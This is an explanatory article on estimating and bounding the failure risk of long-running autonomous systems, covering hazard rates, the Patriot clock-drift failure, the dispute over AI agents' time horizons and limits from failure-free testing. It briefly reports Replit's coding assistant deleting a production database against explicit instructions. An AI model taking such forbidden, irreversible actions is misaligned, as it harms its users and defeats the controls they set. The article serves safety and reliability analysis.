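# Bounding the failure risk of long-running autonomous systems: testing, monitoring, budgets and lifetime limits

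## What it means to bound the risk of a system that keeps running

A long-running autonomous system is a machine or program that works for days, weeks or months without a person directing each step. Examples include satellites, unattended pumping stations, the software that controls an industrial plant and, more recently, AI agents, which are programs in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with software tools. In January 2026, Fortune reported that Michael Truell, chief executive of the coding company Cursor, had announced a web browser that he said "kind of works", built by a swarm of agents that ran for a week with no human intervention (Goldman, 2026).

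The longer an autonomous system runs, the more chances it has to do damage, so whoever decides to switch it on will want an upper limit on the probability that it does. Reliability engineering supplies such limits. Its theory began as a tool that nineteenth-century maritime and life insurers used to set profitable rates, according to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute NIST. The chapter distinguishes quality, the share of units that meet their specification on the first day, from reliability, which concerns how many still meet it after a week, a month or a year.

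### Which failures count, and over how much operation

NIST leaves it to the engineer and the customer to decide what counts as a failure. That decision matters for an autonomous system because some failures only leave a task undone, while harmful failures cause the damage someone is trying to prevent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an average success rate counts a harmless formatting error the same as a deleted file. One of its cases is Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it. The paper measures safety separately, as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity, and leaves the result out of its overall reliability score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the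 remaining 1%.

An agent can also fail at its task without causing harm. As Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) observe in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, an agent that cannot finish its task and hands it to a person may have behaved perfectly safely. Another agent may reach the correct answer through an unsafe tool call. A 95% success rate therefore puts no limit on harm, because damage can occur in the tasks that succeed as well as in those that fail.

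A run is one copy's continuous operation from start or restart to stop. Operating age is how long the current run has lasted. Exposure is the total amount of operation, summed over all copies, in which a failure could have happened. Ten copies that each run for 50 hours accumulate 500 hours of exposure, but none passes an operating age of 50 hours. Readers can easily mistake the 500 hours of exposure for evidence about runs longer than 50 hours.

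### From the hazard rate to the chance of survival

The hazard rate, written h(t), is the chance of failing in the next short interval, per unit of time, given no failure so far. NIST compares it to a car's speedometer: the reading applies to one instant and may change at the next. Only the survivors enter into it. If 1,000 units begin a 720-hour month and nine of them fail during it, the hazard rate over that month is roughly 9 / (1,000 × 720), or 0.0000125 per hour. In the notation of IEEE's *Hazard Function*, a short reference page from the engineers' association,

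h(t) = f(t) / [1 − F(t)]

where F(t) is the probability of failing by age t and f(t) is the density of failures at that age.

Adding up the hazard rate from the start of a run to age t gives the cumulative hazard, H(t). The probability of surviving to t without a failure is then

S(t) = exp(−H(t))

and the probability of having failed is 1 − S(t). The exponential comes from multiplying many small chances of survival. Cut the run into short intervals of length d. The chance of getting through one of them is about 1 − h·d, the chance of getting through them all is the product of these terms, and as the intervals shrink the product approaches exp(−H(t)). The cumulative hazard is not itself a probability, since it can exceed 1, but while it is small it nearly equals the chance of failure.

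A version of the same rule applies to an agent that works in discrete steps. Its chance of survival is the product of (1 − hazard) over the steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cautions that the hazard at a given step is an average over all the histories that reached that step, while the hazard on a particular path may depend on the task and on what has already happened in that run. An average hazard of 0.0001 may include some runs in which an earlier mistake has made harm far more likely.

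Suppose the hazard rate stays at 0.0001 per hour. Over 100 hours, the cumulative hazard is 0.01 and the chance of failure is about 1%. Over 1,000 hours, the cumulative hazard is 0.1 and the chance of failure is about 9.5%. The total risk is higher only because the system runs for longer. The system does not deteriorate, so a run that has reached hour 900 without failing has the same chance of failing in its next 100 hours, about 1%, as a run that has just started.

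Butler and Finelli derive the same curve for software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They model a program that receives K inputs per hour and mishandles each with a fixed probability p. The chance of at least one failure by time t is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), which for small p is very close to 1 − exp(−Kpt). This total risk rises with running time even though the program does not change or wear out.

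When the hazard rate rises with operating age, engineers often use the Weibull model, in which the cumulative hazard H grows as a power k of the age. The hazard rate falls with age if k, called the shape, is below 1, stays constant if k = 1, and rises if k is above 1. NIST's example is an automotive fuel pump with k = 1.5 and a scale of 8,000 hours. After five years at 800 hours a year, H is (4,000 / 8,000)^1.5, about 0.35, so roughly 30% of the pumps have failed. The following invented figures show how much the shape affects the cumulative hazard of three systems that all have H = 0.01 at 100 hours.

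| Shape k | Hazard rate with age | Chance of failure by 100 hours | Chance of failure by 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falls | 1% | 3.1% |
| 1 | constant | 1% | 9.5% |
| 2 | rises | 1% | 63% |

Total risk grows in every row, even the one in which the hazard rate falls. So the fact that longer runs fail more often is not by itself evidence that anything gets worse with age. The 100-hour figure alone is not enough to tell which row applies, and for AI agents that question is open. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a typical curve of success against task length can be compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard within each task.

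### What a bound contains

A bound is an upper limit on the probability of failure over a stated exposure, given with a confidence level and its assumptions. For example, a developer might claim with 95% confidence that the chance of a harmful failure in a 100-hour run is below 2%, assuming that the hazard rate is constant and the work resembles the tests. If any of these parts is missing, nobody can check or use the claim.

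The confidence level describes the method's reliability. A method with 95% confidence sets its limit on the risk too low in at most 5% of test campaigns. Readers often take this to mean a 95% probability that the particular system tested is safe, but calculating that probability would require a prior estimate of how safe such systems tend to be.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for AI agents in which all the parts are visible. A developer draws test tasks at random from a fixed distribution that represents deployment and runs each in an independent session. After every session, the developer computes an upper limit on the chance that the next one will produce a kind of failure not seen before, and testing stops when this limit falls below a chosen threshold. With the chosen confidence,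 the true chance is then below the threshold. The method corrects for the repeated checks. With an ordinary confidence limit, a developer who kept checking and stopped at a favourable moment would stop too early more often than the stated error rate allows. The limit applies to a single session and covers only new kinds of failure, so known kinds that the developer has not fixed need a separate estimate.

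Assumptions about the environment need as much care as the calculations. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue that software reliability is meaningful only for a particular use, and they note that the same operating system can be far more dependable at one site than at another. For AI agents, Pan and colleagues add that changing the model, prompt or tools may invalidate what earlier tests established.

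Seeing no failures falls well short of establishing a bound by this standard. A system with a constant hazard rate of 0.001 per hour will get through a 100-hour test without a failure about 90% of the time, but it will fail in 63% of 1,000-hour runs. Passing the 100-hour test barely distinguishes it from a system with one-tenth the hazard rate, which would pass 99% of the time. NIST describes the general difficulty as a paradox, because the more reliable a product is, the harder it becomes to collect the failures needed to prove its reliability.

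How much a clean record supports also depends on assumptions from outside the record. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an agent can complete a dangerous task with several stages, where the agent's success is the harmful event. Evaluators start the agent at each of four stages ten times, and it fails every attempt. The developer wants 97.5% confidence that the chance of the agent completing the whole task is at most 1%. If a failed attempt in deployment sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and the record supports up to 169 attempts (185 with a computer-assisted calculation). The same record supports only 10 if the agent keeps each stage it has passed, because the four successes no longer need to be consecutive. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a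 stage in deployment than it was from the evaluators' prepared starting point, which the tests do not check.

### Per hour, per action, per copy

A probability of failure also means little without a stated unit, such as per hour or per flight. Littlewood and Strigini list several units in use. A rate per hour suits a system that continuously controls a dangerous process. A nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system is on standby most of the time, so the relevant measure is the probability that it fails when needed. For flight-control software, the risk is highest at take-off and landing, so a figure per flight is more sensible than one per hour.

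The same requirement can look very different when converted to another unit. Butler and Finelli start from a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A program that handles ten inputs a second receives 360,000 in that time, so the permitted failure probability per input is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

Choosing a unit also means assuming something about what causes failures. Suppose an agent has a hazard rate of 0.0001 per hour and performs 60 actions an hour, or about 1.7 failures per million actions. If each action carries its own risk, a faster version that performs 120 actions an hour has twice the hazard rate, and the hourly limit established for the slower version no longer holds. If the risk depends on elapsed time, as with credentials left exposed overnight, the hourly limit may still hold. Determining which assumption is right requires logs that record both hours and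 actions.

Failure counts are even worse when reported without exposure, such as miles driven. Pan and colleagues examined 479 disengagements (when a self-driving test car left autonomous mode) from four companies in California between December 2017 and November 2019. The companies rank differently by total disengagements than by disengagements per mile.

Risk also grows with the number of copies in operation. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even the best-known requirement in civil aviation, fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours, leaves about a 0.1 probability of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Their figure implies about nine hours of operation per aircraft per day. AI agents reach large exposures much faster because they are easy to copy. Cursor describes its browser project as the work of many thousands of agents. If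 1,000 agents worked without a break for a week, they would accumulate 168,000 agent-hours, equivalent to about 19 years of operation for one copy.

At a failure rate of 0.0001 per hour, a single copy has a 9.5% chance of failing within 1,000 hours. An operator running 100 copies for that long should expect nine or ten to fail. That expected number is the same whether the failures are scattered or clustered, but copies of one model share its weaknesses and so may fail together. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of agents as if they were independent.

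### What the safeguards act on

Testing before deployment narrows the range of plausible hazard rates, but it lowers the rate itself only when developers repair what they find. Monitoring aims to stop developing failures before they cause harm, and its coverage is the fraction of developing harmful failures that it detects and stops in time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes adding monitoring after a long-running model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. Surveillance is the statistical tracking of failures and warning signs across all deployed copies, which updates the risk estimate for the whole fleet while there is still time to change course. An operational budget limits exposure by stopping the system or requiring fresh approval once it has used up a fixed allowance of hours, actions or estimated risk. A lifetime limit restricts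 the system's age through restart or replacement. This reduces the hazard rate only if the rate has risen and the restart or replacement returns it to that of a new run, which engineers call renewal.

In a hypothetical case, an operator wants an AI agent to work unattended on assignments of 1,000 hours each, or nearly six weeks of continuous running. The developer has tested the agent for 10,000 hours without a harmful failure. Each assignment is only a tenth of that total, but the total doesn't show how long the individual tests lasted. The developer could have completed ten full-length runs or a thousand runs of ten hours, and in the second case no test covered anything beyond the tenth hour of operation. The operator needs to know how high the chance of a harmful failure in one assignment could still be, at what confidence and on which assumptions. If that chance is too high to accept,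 the operator also needs to know how far it must be reduced by monitoring, a budget or a lifetime limit.

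## Whether failure becomes more likely as a run goes on

An operator can learn little about 1,000-hour runs from ten-hour tests without knowing how the hazard rate changes after the first ten hours. The rate may fall, stay constant or rise as a run goes on, and each pattern has recognisable causes in hardware and software.

### Why the hazard rate falls, holds steady or rises

A hazard rate falls with age when most failures come from faults present at the start. A pump with a cracked seal leaks in its first hours, so one that hasn't leaked after a week probably has a sound seal. Similarly, a program with a mistyped password or a missing library usually stops within minutes, and an AI agent that misreads its instructions may go wrong in its first few actions.

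A constant failure rate comes from shocks whose timing doesn't depend on the system's age. Lightning is as likely to hit a power line in hour 900 of a run as in hour 9. For software, the shock may be a rare input that the program mishandles, as in Butler and Finelli's model. The rate then stays constant as long as such inputs keep arriving at the same pace.

Wear and accumulated state both make the failure rate rise. A bearing loses a little metal with every turn. Software doesn't wear, but a running program accumulates state, which is everything it retains from its work. A program that never releases memory eventually runs out of it, and one that never deletes old log entries fills the disk. An AI agent accumulates state in its context, the text its language model reads before each action, including the agent's earlier mistakes. Restarting a program clears its memory and resets its operating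 age to zero, but it doesn't reverse the wear on a bearing in the pump the program controls.

Most systems face several of these causes at once. If the causes act independently, their hazard rates add. In an invented example, with t in hours,

h(t) = 0.01·exp(−t/10) + 0.0001 + 0.000001·t

The first term stands for early defects, the second for shocks and the third for wear. The total failure rate starts at 0.0101 per hour, falls to about 0.00018 at hour 69 and then climbs to 0.0011 by hour 1,000. Engineers call this shape the bathtub curve. The chance of failure is about 10% in the first 70 hours and about 50% over 1,000 hours. Engineers who stopped testing at hour 70 would have seen the rate fall for almost the whole test.

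### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery protecting the nearby air base was switched on but never engaged the missile. The official account, *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), is a report to Congress by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the federal audit agency. It traces the failure to a calculation that became less accurate the longer the system ran.

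The Patriot's computer counted time in whole tenths of a second since it started. To predict where a missile would appear next, it converted this count into a number with decimals, and its 24-bit registers cut the result short. The converted time was off by about one part in a million, so the error in seconds grew in proportion to the time since the last restart. The computer used the converted time to place the range gate, the region of sky where the radar looked for the missile again. A Scud flies at about five times the speed of sound, so even a small timing error moved the gate a long way.

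| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Officials at the Patriot Project Office told GAO that the system would lose track of a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50% or more. Israeli data showed a 20% shift after eight hours. At that rate the shift would reach 50% after about 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

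By these figures, the chance that this fault would make a battery miss a Scud was close to zero in the first hours of a run and close to certain after hour 20. The fault did harm only when a Scud arrived, so a battery could stay useless for days before anyone found out. Test engineers could have completed a hundred separate eight-hour runs, 800 hours in total, without losing a target to this fault. A single 24-hour run with a simulated missile at the end would have exposed it. Extra batteries with the same software gave no protection, because each would have reached the same error after the same number of hours running.

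The Army had designed the Patriot to move often and to operate for only a few hours at one location. When the Israeli data arrived on 11 February, officials assumed that other users did not run their systems continuously for eight hours or more. They released corrected software on 16 February, but they did not use the data to calculate how long the system could run before it stopped working. A message on 21 February warned users about "very long run times" without specifying how long was too long. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

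American commanders had also chosen not to attach external data recorders, because they believed the recorders might shut the system down. GAO therefore checked the Army's explanation against the program's instructions and repeated the key calculations. The arithmetic is simple, so this check leaves little doubt about the cause.

### How a mixture of runs can look like improvement

The Patriot's deterioration followed directly from its program. More often, an analyst has only a record of when many runs failed, and that record can show a falling hazard rate even when no individual run becomes less likely to fail as it goes on.

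Suppose 1,000 runs start together. Half have a constant hazard rate of 0.1 per hour, perhaps because their tasks are badly specified, and the other half have a constant rate of 0.001 per hour. The analyst cannot tell the groups apart and calculates one average hazard rate over all the runs still going.

| Operating age (hours) | High-rate runs still going | Low-rate runs still going | Average hazard rate per hour |
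|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 0.0505 |
| 10 | 184 | 495 | 0.0278 |
| 20 | 68 | 490 | 0.0130 |
| 50 | 3 | 476 | 0.0017 |

The average failure rate falls about thirtyfold because the high-rate runs drop out. This fall is useful for predicting what a surviving run will do next, since a run that has reached hour 50 almost certainly belongs to the low-rate group. But the rate within each run does not fall, and an operator who assumed it did could make bad decisions. For instance, restarting the survivors would bring the average back to 0.0505 if each restart drew a new task at random.

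Mixing can even hide deterioration. Suppose instead that the hazard rate rises from zero in every run, by 0.02 per hour for each hour of age in half of the runs and by only 0.000008 in the other half. Between hour 10 and hour 30, every run's hazard rate triples, but the average among surviving runs falls from 0.054 to 0.0003 per hour because almost all of the fast-deteriorating runs have failed by then.

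### The dispute over AI agents' time horizons

Mixing is central to a disagreement about AI agents, which concerns data from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) describes how METR assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and used the time people needed for each task as its length. METR had AI agents attempt the tasks and fitted a curve of success rate against length. An agent's time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, it was 59 minutes, but only 15 minutes at an 80% success rate.

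METR's curve, as Zhao writes it, is

S(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/T)^β]

where t is the human time for a task, T is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success declines. This S(t) looks like a survival curve, and a survival curve implies a hazard rate. The hazard in question is the chance of failing per minute of human working time. How long the agent itself ran does not enter into it.

Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed that this hazard is constant. An agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive isotope, equal to its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. A long chain of subtasks would produce this pattern if any single failure caused the whole task to fail and the agent rarely recovered from mistakes.

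If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, of the 50% horizon. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet give 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. He judged that a constant hazard fitted about as well overall as METR's curve, with one parameter instead of two, but he made no formal statistical comparison and said one was needed. Human performance fitted less well. People succeeded at about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard would predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but the measured rate was above 20%.

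In early 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull model and found a falling hazard, with k below 1, for every AI model. Zhao reports Hamilton's estimates of k as between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. On 4 February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gave up the constant-hazard model because k was significantly below 1 for every AI model. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since the Weibull model contains the constant-hazard model and has an extra parameter, so it always fits at least as well.

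The choice of shape makes a large difference at the ends of the curve. Take an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours. Under a constant hazard, it should succeed at 25% of 20-hour tasks and reach 99% reliability on tasks of about nine minutes. Under a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, which Ord gives as typical, it should succeed at 35% of 20-hour tasks but reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about half a minute. METR's curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that it puts the 99% horizon about 20 times further out. He concluded that the task lengths at which agents are reliable enough for much useful work are deeply uncertain.

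In a paper dated November 2026, Zhao objects to inferring the hazard from this curve. Each task in METR's suite has only one length, so the curve compares short tasks with different, longer ones, and some tasks are harder per minute than others. An agent with a constant hazard within each task would still produce a curve that appears to show a falling hazard, because it would fail the harder tasks early. Ord had raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao simulated tasks of varying difficulty, each with a constant hazard, and a Weibull fit gave a shape parameter of 0.53, lower than the values Hamilton found for the leading models.

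Zhao's proof uses a model in which every task has its own difficulty multiplier Z. The agent's cumulative hazard on a task of length t is

H(t) = Z·(t/s)^k

where s is a scale common to all tasks and k is the shape within a task. The observed curve averages exp(−H) over the different values of Z. If METR's curve has steepness β, some distribution of Z reproduces it exactly for every k at or above β, and for no k below it. With β = 0.8, for example, shapes of 0.8, 1 and 2 all give the same curve, although the first means a falling hazard within tasks and the last a rising one. More data of the same kind would not help. The curve can rule out a hazard that falls too fast, but it can never rule out one that rises.

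The steepness β is below 1 when the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rounded horizons are 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of almost exactly a quarter, so β is about 1. At that value, the hazard within tasks can be constant or rising under the statistical model, but not falling.

### What repeated runs add

METR's agents attempted many of the tasks more than once, and Zhao uses the repeats to separate the two explanations. Two runs of the same task face the same difficulty Z, so together they accumulate twice the hazard of one run. The chance that both succeed therefore equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task long enough to double the cumulative hazard. That task is twice as long if the hazard is constant, but only about 1.4 times as long if k = 2, since 1.4 squared is about 2. Zhao can therefore find k by comparing the success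 curves for single runs and pairs, without knowing how the difficulty varies.

The three shapes that gave identical curves now give different results. The figures below are for tasks exactly as long as the agent's 50% horizon, with β = 0.8.

| Shape k within a task | One run succeeds | Two runs both succeed | Length at which one run succeeds as rarely as both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (falling) | 50% | 33% | 2.4 times |
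| 1 (constant) | 50% | 36% | 2 times |
| 2 (rising) | 50% | 43% | 1.4 times |

When runs of the same task nearly always agree, this suggests that tasks differ greatly from one another. These differences flatten the overall curve, so the hazard within each task must rise more steeply to produce the observed curve.

Zhao applied the method to both of METR's public data releases, TH1.0 with 170 tasks and TH1.1 with 228. The releases share 155 tasks and some runs, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experiments. In the main analyses, no model's 95% interval lay entirely within the range that indicates a falling hazard. Zhao calls this a failure to detect a falling hazard, which is a weaker result than evidence against one.

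For the strongest models (those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes), many intervals lie entirely in the range where failure becomes more likely as a run goes on. How many do so depends on which runs and tasks the estimate includes.

| Runs and tasks used | TH1.0: models with a rising hazard | TH1.1: models with a rising hazard |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
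| Only tasks with timed human attempts | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | no estimate | 0 of 6 |

The last two rows weaken the evidence that the hazard rises. METR timed people on some tasks and estimated the human time for others. No TH1.1 model shows a clear rise within either group alone. This is partly because smaller samples widen the intervals, but the central estimates also move towards a constant hazard. The median of 1/k, which equals 1 for a constant hazard and is lower for a rising one, is 0.66 over all eligible TH1.1 models, 0.78 when only timed tasks count and 0.98 when only tasks with estimated times do. The last figure covers fewer models. Zhao suggests that errors in the human times or the mix of tasks might be responsible, but doesn't show that either is.

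The second row guards against another error. Runs launched together may fail together because of a broken server rather than the difficulty of the task, and their agreement would then make the hazard falsely appear to rise. Pairs from different batches are therefore safer evidence. Zhao found no extra agreement within batches, but the check was weak. In simulations with an extra correlation of 0.1, it detected the correlation only 5% to 13% of the time.

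Other assumptions cannot be checked with these data. Zhao's method requires that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, that METR's decisions to rerun tasks were unrelated to the results, and that the overall curve has the form METR fits. Reading k as a change in hazard during a run also requires that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. If longer tasks are a harder kind of task, a k above 1 may mean only that difficulty grows faster than human time.

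Some estimates are large enough to make that second reading hard to dismiss. For GPT-5 in TH1.0, the estimate of k from pairs from different batches is about 3.3, which means that doubling the length of a task would multiply the cumulative hazard by about ten. The interval is wide, and its lower end corresponds to a factor of about four. A tenfold increase looks more like a difference between short and long tasks than like mistakes accumulating during a run. Zhao leaves the question open and proposes an experiment in which agents repeatedly attempt the same task at several lengths.

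*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), which used a larger task suite, shows how loosely human time tracks difficulty. The study ran ten open-source models three times each, with two kinds of supporting software, on 396 tasks that take people from under five minutes to over two hours. The score, which gives partial credit for completed subtasks, fell from 0.90 on the shortest software engineering tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. A single hazard per human-minute could not describe both kinds of work, and averaging over them would mix unlike tasks, the problem Zhao warns about.

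### Experiments that lengthen the task itself

Some researchers avoid the problem by making every step of a task equally easy and adding more steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. In each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models did the first turn almost perfectly.

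If accuracy stayed at 99% per turn, a model would have an even chance of completing 69 turns without a mistake. Qwen3-32B, the best performer in this test, dropped below an even chance within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns declined as the task went on, so a constant error rate can't fully explain the result.

To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues edited the model's record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct record, smaller models were less accurate than at the start because the context was longer. This effect was almost absent in the largest models tested, which had more than 200 billion parameters. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, even in these large models. The researchers call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make new errors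 when it reads its own past ones.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 thinking models, which reason at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Removing old turns from the context helped the non-thinking models, but asking them to check their own work did not fully solve the problem. Many current agents use thinking models, so the experiment gives a plausible cause of rising error rates but no good estimate of how much it affects these agents. Sinha and colleagues caution that success on such a simple task is necessary but not sufficient for success on real tasks.

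Serval (2026) asked in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* which abilities fail first. He gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, a ledger of 400 records to process one at a time. At each step the model had to add two numbers, keep count of the records so far and notice whether the record's code had appeared before. He ran 20 episodes on each of two machines.

Error rates for the three abilities followed different patterns over the episode, which a single overall rate would have hidden. The counter made no errors in 8,000 steps on either machine. Errors in processing the current record showed no clear trend, though the data could not exclude a moderate rise. The hazard rate for failing to recognise duplicates rose from 0.0019 per step in the first half of the episode to 0.011 in the second.

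Even the clear rise in duplicate errors came partly from harder questions arriving later, as with METR's tasks. Codes that had first appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier were harder to recognise, and they could only come up late in the episode. When the gap was 5 or 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 duplicates before step 200 and 4 of 100 afterwards, so the miss rate did not rise for questions of the same difficulty. But the model also reported new codes as duplicates more often. On the first machine, it did so for 1 of 3,860 new codes before step 200 and 39 of 3,740 afterwards. Serval's design cannot separate the effects of elapsed steps, context length and the number of codes already seen.

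Serval also tested whether self-conditioning could explain the increase by counting only steps with no earlier error of any kind. The hazard still rose, from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385 on the first machine, and similarly on the second. These counts are small, but they suggest that something besides past errors contributed to the increase.

Serval's experiments with the counter show how a fault in accumulated state can persist. He raised the model's own recorded count by ten, and in all 20 episodes the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When an outside program supplied the true count before every message, the model returned to it within one or two steps. Inserting a block of irrelevant text before each record also broke the counter in all 20 episodes on both machines. The counter's perfect record therefore held only under the conditions of the original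 test.

After step 173, the duplicate-recognition hazard was lower for larger models, at 0.013 per step for the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.0016 for the 14-billion model and 0.0005 for the 32-billion model. The largest model's episodes also varied widely. Of 20 episodes, 5 had their first failure of any kind within 25 steps and 6 never failed. This pattern was not statistically significant under Serval's strictest correction. If the pattern is real, pooled data from such a model would show a falling hazard through mixing alone, because the more failure-prone episodes tend to fail first.

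### From unfinished tasks to harmful failures

METR's data record whether an agent finished a task, and the experiments by Sinha and colleagues and by Serval record wrong answers. None of them measures harmful failures per hour of operation. An agent might take 40 minutes to do programming that would take a person eight hours, then monitor a server for two days. Nearly all of the time in which it could fail would be spent monitoring, and its time horizon doesn't measure how likely it is to fail then.

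*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) measured behaviour by the step at which it occurred, as a study of harmful failures would have to do. In 84,540 runs with eight language models, an agent could take a reward of 1 at any of 20 steps, which ended the run, or wait until the end for a reward of 2. About a sixth of the agents took the smaller reward. Doing so was a lapse in patience rather than an unsafe act, because the rules allowed it.

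The hazard rate for such a lapse differed in shape between models. It was nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, spiked at the start for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and peaked once early and once late for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small. But these profiles combine runs under very different instructions. Telling an agent to act as a child, rather than as an adult, multiplied the odds of a lapse at each step by 8.65. Some of the early spike may therefore come from runs more prone to lapses dropping out first, as in the mixing example.

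The shape for harmful failures depends partly on how many things must go wrong. If one mistake is enough to cause harm, such as a command that erases the wrong database, self-conditioning has no earlier error to act on. If harm takes two mistakes, the hazard rises with age even when the mistakes themselves arrive at a constant rate. Suppose an agent makes mistakes at a rate of 0.01 per hour, nobody repairs the first one, and the second does the damage. The hazard rate for harm at age t is then

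h(t) = 0.0001·t / (1 + 0.01·t)

which comes to about 0.0001 per hour at hour 1, 0.0009 at hour 10 and 0.005 at hour 100. A ten-hour run ends in harm about 0.5% of the time. A developer who assumed a constant hazard would extrapolate that figure to 37% for a 1,000-hour run, when the true chance is above 99.9%.

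## What failure-free testing can establish

We assume for now that the hazard rate is constant, so only the total exposure matters. A developer can then use a failure-free test record to calculate an upper limit on that rate with very little mathematics.

### From a clean record to a limit

If the hazard rate is λ per hour, the chance of completing T hours of testing without a failure is exp(−λT). The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. At one particular rate its chance is exactly 5%:

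exp(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / T, or about 3/T

If a system runs for T hours without failing, its failure rate is at most 3/T with 95% confidence, because a system with a higher rate would get through the test less than one time in twenty. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates both cases. Showing that software fails less than once in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 failure-free hours at 95% confidence and 460,000 at 99%. For a system that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown, the same rule applies with demands in place of hours.

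The developer in the hypothetical case has tested an agent for 10,000 hours without a harmful failure. The hazard rate is then at most 0.0003 per hour with 95% confidence. Over an assignment of 1,000 hours, a tenth of the testing time, the cumulative hazard could be as high as 0.3, which corresponds to a 26% chance of harmful failure.

| Limit on harmful failure per 1,000-hour assignment | Failure-free hours needed (95% confidence) | Time with one copy | Time with 1,000 copies |
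|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28,000 | 3.2 years | 28 hours |
| 1% | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 0.1% | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| 0.01% | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |

A good system can also fail such a test by bad luck. If the agent's true hazard rate were 0.0001 per hour, a third of the limit the test supports, it would complete 10,000 hours without a failure only 37% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a rate about 1/28 of that limit. One failure in the 10,000 hours would raise the limit to about 0.00047 per hour, or 38% per assignment.

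### A prediction of 9% and a limit of 26%

The limit of 26% is not a forecast. Littlewood and Strigini calculate a forecast from the same kind of record by treating every hazard rate as equally plausible before the test. They then weight each rate by exp(−λT), its chance of producing the clean record. Averaging over these weights, the chance of surviving another t hours is

T / (T + t)

When t equals T, this probability is one half. A system that has worked for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of working for another 1,000, and establishing an even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires first observing a billion. The agent's chance of completing one assignment without failing is 10,000/11,000, so its predicted chance of failure is about 9%.

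An operator who accepts the starting assumption can use 9% as the best single estimate of the risk on the next assignment. Littlewood and Strigini call that assumption rather unrealistic, and a different one would give a different forecast. The 26% limit, which requires no such assumption, is the risk at the highest failure rate that the test has not excluded.

The distinction matters more when the operator plans many assignments, because they all share the same unknown rate. If the rate lies near the limit, about 26 of 100 assignments will fail, not nine. The operator also cannot compound the 9% as if it were a known risk. That would give a 61% chance of at least one failure in ten assignments, whereas the formula gives 50%, since ten assignments together last as long as the test. The figures differ because each assignment that ends safely is further evidence of a low rate.

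### Targets beyond the reach of testing

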